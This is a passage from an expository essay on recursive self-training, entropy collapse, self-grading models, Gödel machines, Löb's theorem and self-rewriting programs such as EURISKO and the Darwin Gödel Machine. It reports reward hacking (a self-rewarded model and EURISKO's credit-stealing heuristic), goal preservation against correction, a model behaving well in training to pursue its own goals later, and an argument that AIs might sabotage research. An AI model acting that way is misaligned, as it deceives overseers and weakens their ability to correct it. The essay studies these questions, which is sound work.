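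r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞.

Each term is the share of the pool that consists of fresh real data. With batches of equal size, w is roughly 1/t in round t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the fit converges even though synthetic data outnumber real data 99 to 1. The fit can converge even if the real fraction shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. It converges if the fraction falls as 1/ln t, which is still 7% after a million rounds, but gets stuck at a wrong answer if the fraction falls as 1/√t, which is 0.1% by then. If the pool instead doubled every round, w would stay at one half, and the fit would converge even with a real fraction that falls as 1/√t.

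"Collapse" in this paper includes getting stuck, which is a much milder outcome than the one Shumailov and colleagues described. With no fresh real data, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its starting value.

But convergence only describes what happens over infinite time. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls as fast as it would with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it falls far more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and 10^15 times as much when 99% is. In the paper's simulations with 99% synthetic data, the error rose by 62% before it started to fall. Anyone running that process for a realistic time would see it fail, even though the error converges eventually.

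Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on a standard set of small pictures. The quality stayed better than at the start as long as a fixed share of the training pictures was real, but never improved without real pictures. When the synthetic share was large, the quality stopped improving after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect that their simple model and training method caused this.

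Amin and colleagues prove that, for some learning problems, training on all the real and synthetic data pooled together can stall once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Suppose a machine part breaks above 50 degrees, but the first sample contains nothing between 50 and 60, so the first model puts the limit at 60. Later data cover the gap, but 60% of the labels come from the model, which labels those temperatures safe. A limit of 60 still fits the most labels, no matter how much more data is added.

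They also prove that other methods succeed where pooling fails, if computing time is unlimited. These methods can take the earlier models' predictions into account. In the example, any label that contradicts the earlier model must be real, so a learner that looked for contradictions would soon move the limit down. The outcome therefore depends on how the learner uses the data as well as on how much of it is real.

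Many companies' models now train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, treat this as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. A model that learns only from itself collapses. A model can avoid collapse without seeing real data directly if all its sources trace back to a stable source, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. A model that learns from both a stable source and a collapsing model still collapses.

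### Damage that average scores miss

The self-tuning controller in a crosswind seemed to be improving until shortly before it lost control, and a language model trained on its own output can also seem to improve before it gets worse. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on its own output for ten generations. After three, its perplexity had improved from 31 to 25, but its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, had fallen by 39%. By the tenth, its perplexity was 208. In five runs with another small model, entropy typically halved two generations before perplexity rose sharply.

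Models were also harder to repair after more generations. Brief retraining with 0.5% real data brought a second-generation model's perplexity down to 64, but an eighth-generation model's only to 124. Longer retraining with 10% real data brought both to around 40.

Zhang proposes a regulator that cuts the share of synthetic data when entropy falls. The regulator and a constant synthetic share of 27%, the regulator's average, both prevented collapse in every run, and the constant share gave slightly better results. Zhang notes that nobody would know the right constant in advance, but the experiment gives no evidence that adapting the share helps.

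Category counts can also mislead, because a category can stay full while its contents change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real clothing pictures and its own slightly distorted output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The distortions had blurred the real bags and changed pictures of other items just enough for the classifier to label them as bags.

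Narrowing is sometimes harmless. A language whose irregular verb forms die out loses variety, but its speakers can still say everything they need to. Similarly, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* models a chain of learners, each trained on data from the one before, and predicts that the chain can settle on a dataset with more regular structure. This prediction comes from a very simple kind of network and, according to the paper, needs extending.

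### Letting a verifier choose

In the cases described so far, each model learns from everything its predecessor produced. Developers often filter the output first, and filtering with a verifier, such as a program that runs code against tests, can make successive models improve instead of degrade.

Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, the odds of being right are nine times higher, 27:7 instead of 3:7. If the next model reproduces what it was trained on, it is right 79% of the time. After another round, it is right 97% of the time. The improvement comes from information that the verifier adds, and without a verifier the odds would stay the same, apart from sampling error.

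Repeated filtering also amplifies the verifier's mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of the original answers are wrong but always pass, while right answers pass only 90% of the time. The ratio of these wrong answers to right ones then grows by about 11% each round, and after 55 rounds the wrong answers outnumber the right ones. A verifier that is good enough for one round may therefore be far too weak for a hundred.

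A model trained on its own output can lose variety even if a perfect verifier filters out every wrong answer. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. Each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the ratio of the better method to the worse one by 1.5. After ten rounds, the better method accounts for 98% of attempts, and the overall success rate has risen from 75% to almost 90%. But the method that has nearly disappeared may be the only one that works on some harder problem that wasn't part of the filtering.

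### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards runs this kind of loop continuously. A model produces several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Developers use this method to train models to reason about mathematics and code.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured what happens to entropy in eleven models from four families. It fell almost at once and kept falling towards zero. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, it was down by 73%, and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gains. Performance R and entropy H followed the formula

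R = b − a·e^H,

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. For k equally likely words, e^H equals k, so the formula relates performance to the number of options the model is still considering. That number can't fall below one. On this account performance can't rise above b − a, and a model gets there by using up its uncertainty.

Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to the connection between a choice's probability and its reward. When likely choices also earn the most reward, training makes them even more likely and entropy drops. Rewarding an unlikely choice raises entropy, but a model that is already fairly good gets most of its rewards from likely choices.

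The process can also stop the model from learning further. Training of this kind usually compares answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when its answers are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per question, this happens on less than 1% of questions if the model is right half the time, but on 92% if it is right 99% of the time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR (2026)* describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle, and found that entropy collapsed further in models that had trained more on worked examples beforehand.

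The ceiling in the formula can change. Cui and colleagues restrained the updates that reduced entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running their method, this beat the standard method by an average of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. Increasing the randomness when the model generates answers helps less. *STARE (2026)* reports that it only delays the collapse.

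Researchers were still running into the problem in 2026. *What Broke & Why (2026)* reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. *Long-MDR (2026)* concerns research agents that use tools more than 75 times in one task, where an early choice of what to investigate can determine the rest of the investigation. When entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising, its developers go back to a saved copy and resume training with a stronger incentive to explore. They require both signs because a model that has learned the right answer should be certain of it, so falling entropy is harmful only when it rules out something the model still needs.

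Too much entropy is also a danger. In the runs that *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics (2026)* examined, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply. Suppressing the updates that would raise entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that would lower it made the collapse come sooner. A fix for too little entropy could therefore cause too much, and vice versa.

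### Models that grade themselves

Verifiers need correct answers or tests, and for many questions nobody has them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without either. The model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and they rewarded every answer that matched the most common one.

The training worked surprisingly well for a while. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high as before on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, its score rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the score that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

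The model's reward suddenly jumped as its accuracy collapsed. It had learned to write a string of more or less random text and then give the same answer to almost every problem, so its answers agreed perfectly with each other. This maximizes the reward, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth (2025)* proves that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. Similarly, under the equation dx/dt = x − x³, a slightly positive x moves towards 1 and a slightly negative x moves towards −1.

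The method can still correct the model's wrong answers, even though each question reinforces the answer the model already favours, because all questions in a batch update the same parameters. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that a question's own contribution makes up less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

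Right votes push the parameters in a shared direction, so their combined effect over a batch of B questions grows as B, while wrong votes mostly push in unrelated directions and theirs grows only as √B. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels, and found that the number of errors mattered much less than whether they had something in common. Flipping 30% of the labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule that swapped the labels of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones ruined it.

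This also suggests why the training in Shafayat's experiment eventually failed. Giving the same stock answer to every problem is an error that all the problems share, so it doesn't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues warn that widely held misconceptions could have the same effect. Even in their runs, which didn't collapse, the model trained on correct answers performed better in the end.

The damage can be narrow. In *Co-rewarding (2025)*, models that collapsed under majority voting inserted a wrong but consistent final answer, but their reasoning stayed largely orderly and their scores on coding tests hardly changed. Models that had learned to maximise their own confidence also got worse at other tasks.

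Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. Checking the model against a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the training set, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse for much longer. Another remedy removed the recursive part of the process by taking the majority votes once, from the original model, and never updating them. Training became far more stable, and performance was about as good as when the model kept regrading itself.

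Another approach is to reward rare answers, so that the majority never takes over completely. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong such a push has to be. In one version of their model, a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at first. If one gets slightly ahead, the reward for agreement increases its lead at a rate of 0.1, and a push towards equal probabilities reduces it at a rate c. The answers stay spread out if c is above 0.1. Reversing a collapse takes a stronger push than preventing one, because once one answer has taken over, c has to exceed about 0.28 to dislodge it. Between these two values, both states are stable, and the starting point determines which one results.

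In a test on a small mathematics model, a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse. The model became more likely to find the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to find it on a single attempt. A bonus that favours no particular answer can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer the majority, because something else has to recognise it as correct.

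### Self-play in Go

In the board game Go, the rules determine which player wins, so they provide a check on a model's own output. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random moves and trained only on games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Its training data were entirely synthetic, unlike the data in most of the language experiments. But it learned to predict the winner of each game, which depended on the stones on the board and not on the program's own judgment. If it began to overrate some kind of position, it would start to lose games from that position, and the losses would bring its estimate back down. This would happen even if both players shared the mistaken view, because each game would still have one winner and one loser. With majority voting,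 by contrast, 32 copies of the same mistake earn a full reward.

Even with correct scoring, self-play left gaps in what Go programs learned. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that had also learned through self-play and was stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by surrounding a large ring of KataGo's stones that the program wrongly evaluated as safe. Such rings had rarely appeared in ordinary self-play, so KataGo had seldom lost games because of this mistake. Here too, the verifier had kept the program accurate in the situations that came up in training, but not outside them.

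Some researchers now have language models write their own problems as well as solve them. Shafayat and colleagues mention a system in which a model sets itself coding problems and a computer checks the solutions by running them, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision (2026)* describes another system that relies on majority votes, and notes that agreement gives no independent guarantee of correctness. Running the code avoids that weakness, but the model still chooses the problems, so it can neglect a whole class of them, as KataGo neglected rings.

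## Self-rewriting by proof: the Gödel machine and trust in successors

Tests show how a program behaves only on the cases tried, which is why KataGo's weakness survived its training. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that could rewrite any of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the change was worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

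### How the machine decides

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, however poor. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to both. It works from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. These describe the hardware, the environment, the resources that computing uses and the machine's own initial code. They also define a utility function, the quantity the machine should maximise, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

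In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself from a description it contains. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a text to copy. Because the machine copies the description, the description does not have to include a description of itself, which would in turn need its own description, and so on.

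Von Neumann also thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while above it "the phenomenon of synthesis, if properly arranged, can become explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that self-improving language models face a similar threshold, which they would cross once they could simulate their own workings. This ability may be necessary for some kinds of self-improvement, but it can't be enough, since a program a few lines long can print its own code without being able to improve it.

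The proof searcher writes candidate rewrites along with proofs about them. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so it can't slip in an invalid step. The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved that, at some time t in the near future,

utility if it switches at t > utility if it doesn't.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns one point a day. It finds a rewrite that would earn two points a day but end the search. If it kept searching, it would find a rewrite that earns three points a day after 40 days. Switching now would earn 200 points and waiting would earn 40 + 60 × 3 = 220, so it should wait. If the better rewrite took 60 days to find, waiting would earn only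 180, and it should switch.

Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the rewrite only has to be better than waiting for whatever the current searcher would find later. If the searcher is slow, almost any improvement meets that standard.

The condition also covers later rewrites. The utility of switching depends on everything the new code will do, including any changes it makes to itself, so if the axioms are true, the machine can't accept a rewrite whose expected later harm outweighs its benefits. It can change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one.

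Changes to any other part of the code have to pass the same test, and the machine can delete any part once it proves that doing so would raise its score. Schmidhuber points out that if the most rewarding life consists of repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Spiegelman's RNA shed its unused genes in much the same way. A machine that did this because of a mistaken axiom would no longer have the proof searcher it needed to correct the mistake.

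### Why nobody has put one to work

The first obstacle is the time needed to find a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. With 64 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 64^20, or about 1 in 10^36. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes roughly 10^39 steps, or about 40 trillion years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

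Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own searcher, and that some early proofs may be short. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time the change takes. But the original, slow searcher still has to find the first such proof.

Describing the world in axioms may be even harder. To prove that a new version of a chatbot would serve its users better, the machine would need true axioms about what people will ask and what helps them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that an agent that is part of its environment has to rely on models small enough to fit inside that environment. Schmidhuber allows axioms about probabilities, which helps, but a proof that uses them is only as reliable as the probabilities.

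Zhang and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement. For example, a rewrite might behave exactly like the old version until some calculation finishes, and better from then on. To judge that rewrite, a program would have to know whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can settle such questions. A Gödel machine can still stay safe by ignoring any rewrite it can't judge, though it will miss some improvements.

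Learning theory adds a limit that applies even when a rewrite really does improve performance. Suppose a system chooses among N possible rules by checking them on n examples. With 95% confidence, every rule's error rate on new cases lies within

√(ln(40N)/(2n))

of its error rate on the examples. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, that is about 7 percentage points. If the system rewrites itself so that it can consider 2^1,000 rules, the figure rises to 59 points and the guarantee is worthless. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) proves a general version: such guarantees survive self-modification only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model the system could turn itself into. These are worst-case guarantees, and large neural networks often do well on new cases without them. But a system that relied on such a guarantee could lose it through a series of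 rewrites that each looked like progress.

According to Zhang and colleagues, developers of practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical tests. One of those systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its rewrites on programming tasks.

### Löb's theorem

Even with unlimited computing power and perfect axioms, a self-rewriting reasoner has trouble trusting the next version of itself. It can't check all its successor's decisions in advance, because they will depend on things the successor hasn't discovered yet. So it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true.

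In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, generation after generation, like tiles in a repeating pattern. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T can prove P". Löb's theorem is:

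if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only when it can already prove P, so it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T can prove L, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P, and suppose that L is provable. Then T can prove "if L is provable, then P". T can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. So T can prove P, and by the assumption P is true. This argument shows that if L is provable, then P, which is what L states. The argument can be carried out within T, so T proves L. T can then also prove that L is provable, and P follows.

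An agent might take an action only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe. To trust a faster successor that uses the same theory and rule, it must prove in T, for every action, "if T can prove this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. A sound agent therefore can't complete this proof, so it has to refuse to build a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

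An agent that requires proof before approving a successor can trust one that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true", let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve any others. Each generation may be much faster than the last, but it can prove less, and starting from a higher level only adds generations before the approvals stop. Limiting computing power doesn't remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners that can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

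### Ways round the obstacle

One proposal, parametric polymorphism, replaces the level number with a placeholder whose value no agent knows, so every generation can use the same code. But each guarantee is still one step weaker than the last, even though the code no longer shows it.

Letting agents trust themselves completely causes a different failure. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button, but would rather not press it today. It reasons that tomorrow's version will press the button or make sure a later one does, so waiting is safe. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

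Agents could also accept less than certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a market where simple trading programs bet on the statements, and it sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. A logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs. If it learns that it will later assign a statement a very high probability, it assigns the statement a high probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because this trust falls short of certainty. But the method's guarantees hold only in the long run, it could be badly wrong at any given time, and it is far too slow to use.

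An agent can also trust its future beliefs without trusting its successor's actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities. But Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of a decision theory in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything.

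When a system accepts probabilities instead of proof, small doubts add up. If each handover to a successor independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving what matters, the chance that it survives 100 handovers is about 90%.

### When an agent would keep its goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal-directed system would give its own goals to successors it trusts. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips can predict that a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer clips, so it will resist having its goal changed. It doesn't need to value keeping the goal for its own sake, because keeping the goal helps it make more clips.

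The argument tacitly assumes that the machine judges the future by its present values. Tom Everitt and colleagues examined this assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Suppose the machine can make 100 paper clips, or change its goal to making staples and make 500 of those. Judging by its present values, it compares 100 clips with none and keeps its goal. If it instead judges each future by the values it would have then, it compares a score of 100 with one of 500 and switches. A goal that any outcome satisfies would be better still, and Everitt and colleagues proved that agents that judge futures this way will adopt such a goal if they can.

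An agent that applies its present values may still alter its goals by accident if it doesn't realise that its future self will act on the changed values, because it sees no harm in the change. In their model, an agent keeps its goals if it uses its present values and correctly predicts how a changed version would behave. Schmidhuber's machine meets both conditions when its axioms are true. Such an agent could still have reasons to change its goals, for example if someone offered the clip-maker a million clips to start wanting staples.

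The utility function in these models is an explicit formula that the agent can read and copy, whereas in a trained neural network, whatever plays the role of a goal is spread across billions of parameters.

### Salib's argument that AIs would hold back

This difference is central to *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people because high ability is compatible with almost any goal, most goals give a system reasons to seek resources and protect itself, and it is hard to make its goals match its creator's. He points out that an AI considering a more capable successor is in the same position as the humans who made it.

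Copying the training objective wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because that is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a successor with the same objective. The successor finds that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor is better at the original objective, but to the first AI it is a powerful rival that would take its metal for casting. Salib cites a real case of such mislearning, in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. When they gave it more keys than chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

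Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and making a successor share its goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument but few can advance AI research. He also thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of shared goals. A roughly human-level AI would therefore see the risk before it could deal with it. He predicts progress would level off around that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

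AIs would also have to resist competing with each other. Salib suggests that they could cooperate by showing each other their code, and Löb's theorem helps here. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both can then prove "if our cooperation is provable, we will cooperate", so by Löb's theorem their cooperation is provable, and they cooperate. But each program must be able to understand the other's code, which Salib admits may be a hard problem for neural networks.

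His argument exposes a gap in the classic case for self-improvement, which assumes that an AI's goals will pass safely to its successor. But he limits it to AIs that pursue their own goals and know they have them, so it doesn't apply to a tool that improves AI because people tell it to. He also accepts that humans may go ahead regardless of what the AIs prefer.

The second concession weakens Salib's argument more than he allows. Suppose an AI that stays in use would achieve 30% of what it wants, a successor with the same goals would achieve all of it, and a successor with different goals would achieve none. The AI should build a successor only if the chance of shared goals is above 30%. But suppose its developers will replace it next year anyway, with a model that has a 10% chance of sharing its goals. If the AI refuses to help, it can now expect only 10% of what it wants, so it should help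 if its involvement would raise that chance at all. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running obsolete models, but he treats this as a reason for AIs to sabotage research. An AI that couldn't sabotage research undetected would have a reason to take part and influence the successor's goals.

Recognising a danger may also have little effect on what a system does. Salib's evidence that AIs would see the risk includes GPT-4's ability to explain it. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* argues that in recent incidents, AI agents knew the consequences of their actions but did not give that knowledge weight when acting.

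### Goal protection in a trained model

Some models do consider how their behaviour will affect later versions. In October 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). In transcripts from standard tests, GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test scenarios didn't mention training or future models.

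Omohundro predicted roughly this reasoning. But a Gödel machine decides whether to accept a rewrite, while GLM-5.3 can influence the result of its training only through how it behaves. The transcripts don't show that it succeeded in protecting anything, or how often it reasons this way. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably came from reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to think about how its developers were testing and rewarding it. If so, the habit is a by-product of training rather than evidence of a settled goal.

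In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. The same reasoning could protect bad goals. A model could behave well during training so that its developers saw nothing to correct, then pursue its own goals after release. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, because a model that had used it successfully might pass every test at the end.

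## Programs that rewrite themselves by trial: EURISKO to Hyperagents

A program can try rewriting itself and keep the rewrite if it works, even if it can't prove that the rewrite is an improvement. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived an early program of this kind, EURISKO.

### Rules that edit rules

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier program by Lenat that explored elementary mathematics by altering short pieces of code. For example, AM could take the test for "a set whose members are all sets", replace "set" with "list" throughout, and get the test for a broader concept. About 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided it towards promising changes. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM made super-intelligent machines seem close, "with amazingly simple methods to boot". But AM stalled after reaching arithmetic. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko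 Appear to Work*, it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

The remedy was to let heuristics work on other heuristics. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program stored each heuristic as a record with dozens of labelled slots, including slots for when the heuristic applied, what it did, who or what had created it, and how often it had worked. A slot called Worth held a score between 0 and 1,000, which the program raised or lowered according to how useful the heuristic proved.

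EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as everything else in the program, so any heuristic could examine or change any other. One heuristic, for generalising whatever had often succeeded, selected a much-used heuristic called H12. Another then loosened H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it, then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, proved useful, and EURISKO kept it.

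EURISKO had its best-known success in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It simulated battles between designs, drew rules from the results and used those rules to guide the next designs. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the game's rules. Much of what it found were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 became 10. EURISKO's ships needed 99 crew and carried 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

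### Credit without merit

The search also found loopholes in EURISKO itself. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever any part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

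Another heuristic called for deleting every heuristic that EURISKO had written, including itself. EURISKO happened to delete this one among the first, which Lenat calls lucky. If the program had deleted this heuristic last, it would have lost everything it had learned about how to search.

Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would improve its own control code, the part that decides what to work on next. Its edits to that code "always resulted in bugs", and its edits to the rest of its code were only a little more successful. Lisp, the language it ran in, has a quick test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO tried replacing the slower test with the quick one in its own code, which occasionally made it faster but usually introduced an error. It also found a way to overwrite basic Lisp data that wrecked the environment it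 was running in.

EURISKO kept working through all this largely because Lenat repaired it. He often ran it overnight, and each morning he deleted the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and the program 40%. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 how heavily EURISKO relied on its user to evaluate its results. The program therefore provides good evidence about how self-rewriting goes wrong, but little about whether such a program can correct itself.

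### Why EURISKO ran out of steam

Lenat's explanation starts with the size of the pieces being edited. He describes large programs as having thousands of parts in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change is far more likely to break the program than improve it. AM had worked because many useful mathematical concepts are very short pieces of Lisp. Each added symbol multiplies the number of possible pieces, as it does for Schmidhuber's proof searcher. As AM built new concepts from earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its random edits stopped producing anything useful.

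Heuristics had the same problem from the start, because some of them were more than a page long. Lenat solved this by splitting them among more and more slots. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, random edits began to produce good heuristics again. But the slots had to suit the subject, and EURISKO needed a new kind of slot for roughly every seven heuristics it found. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 interesting new concepts, 11 of which were valuable heuristics. None of these heuristics was both powerful and specific to the mathematics EURISKO was exploring.

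People also had to supply the starting knowledge. Lenat typed in 146 concepts for the war game alone. According to LessWrong's article on EURISKO, the burden of entering knowledge by hand led him to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat calls the lack of such a database the major bottleneck to automated learning.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that after failures like these, people in the field came to call the idea of a machine improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Every such program had stalled at a disappointingly low level, and genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, had hit the same limit on complexity as AM and EURISKO. Hall accepts this record but doesn't conclude that such programs must always stall. He argues that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at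 single cells, since larger organisms give mutation a larger space to search. He thinks evolution must have some way of narrowing the search as it builds complexity, and that programmers might find it.

His main counterexample is science. Individual people stop learning, get stuck in their opinions and die, but the scientific community as a whole shows no sign of a limit on what it can learn. Hall therefore thought unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist, and he expected a slower take-off than some writers feared. Science shows that a process can keep improving for centuries after any one participant would have stalled, but its record so far can't prove that the process has no limit.

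Large language models later removed much of the obstacle that had stopped EURISKO. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing and code doesn't need 146 hand-typed concepts, and it can propose sensible page-long edits. Ren and colleagues argue that this greatly shrinks the space a self-improving program has to search. The program still needs a way to judge the edits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

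Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests and a form of natural selection. They started with a simple coding agent made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent could rewrite its scaffold but not the model.

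The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, and so are agents with fewer working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent analyse the logs of its own test results and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code.
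4. Test the resulting child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

A child passes the last step if it keeps the ability that all further rewriting depends on, even if it is no better than its parent. Spiegelman's RNA had to meet a similar condition, since a molecule that replicase could no longer copy left no descendants. Both conditions protect very little beyond the ability to produce another generation.

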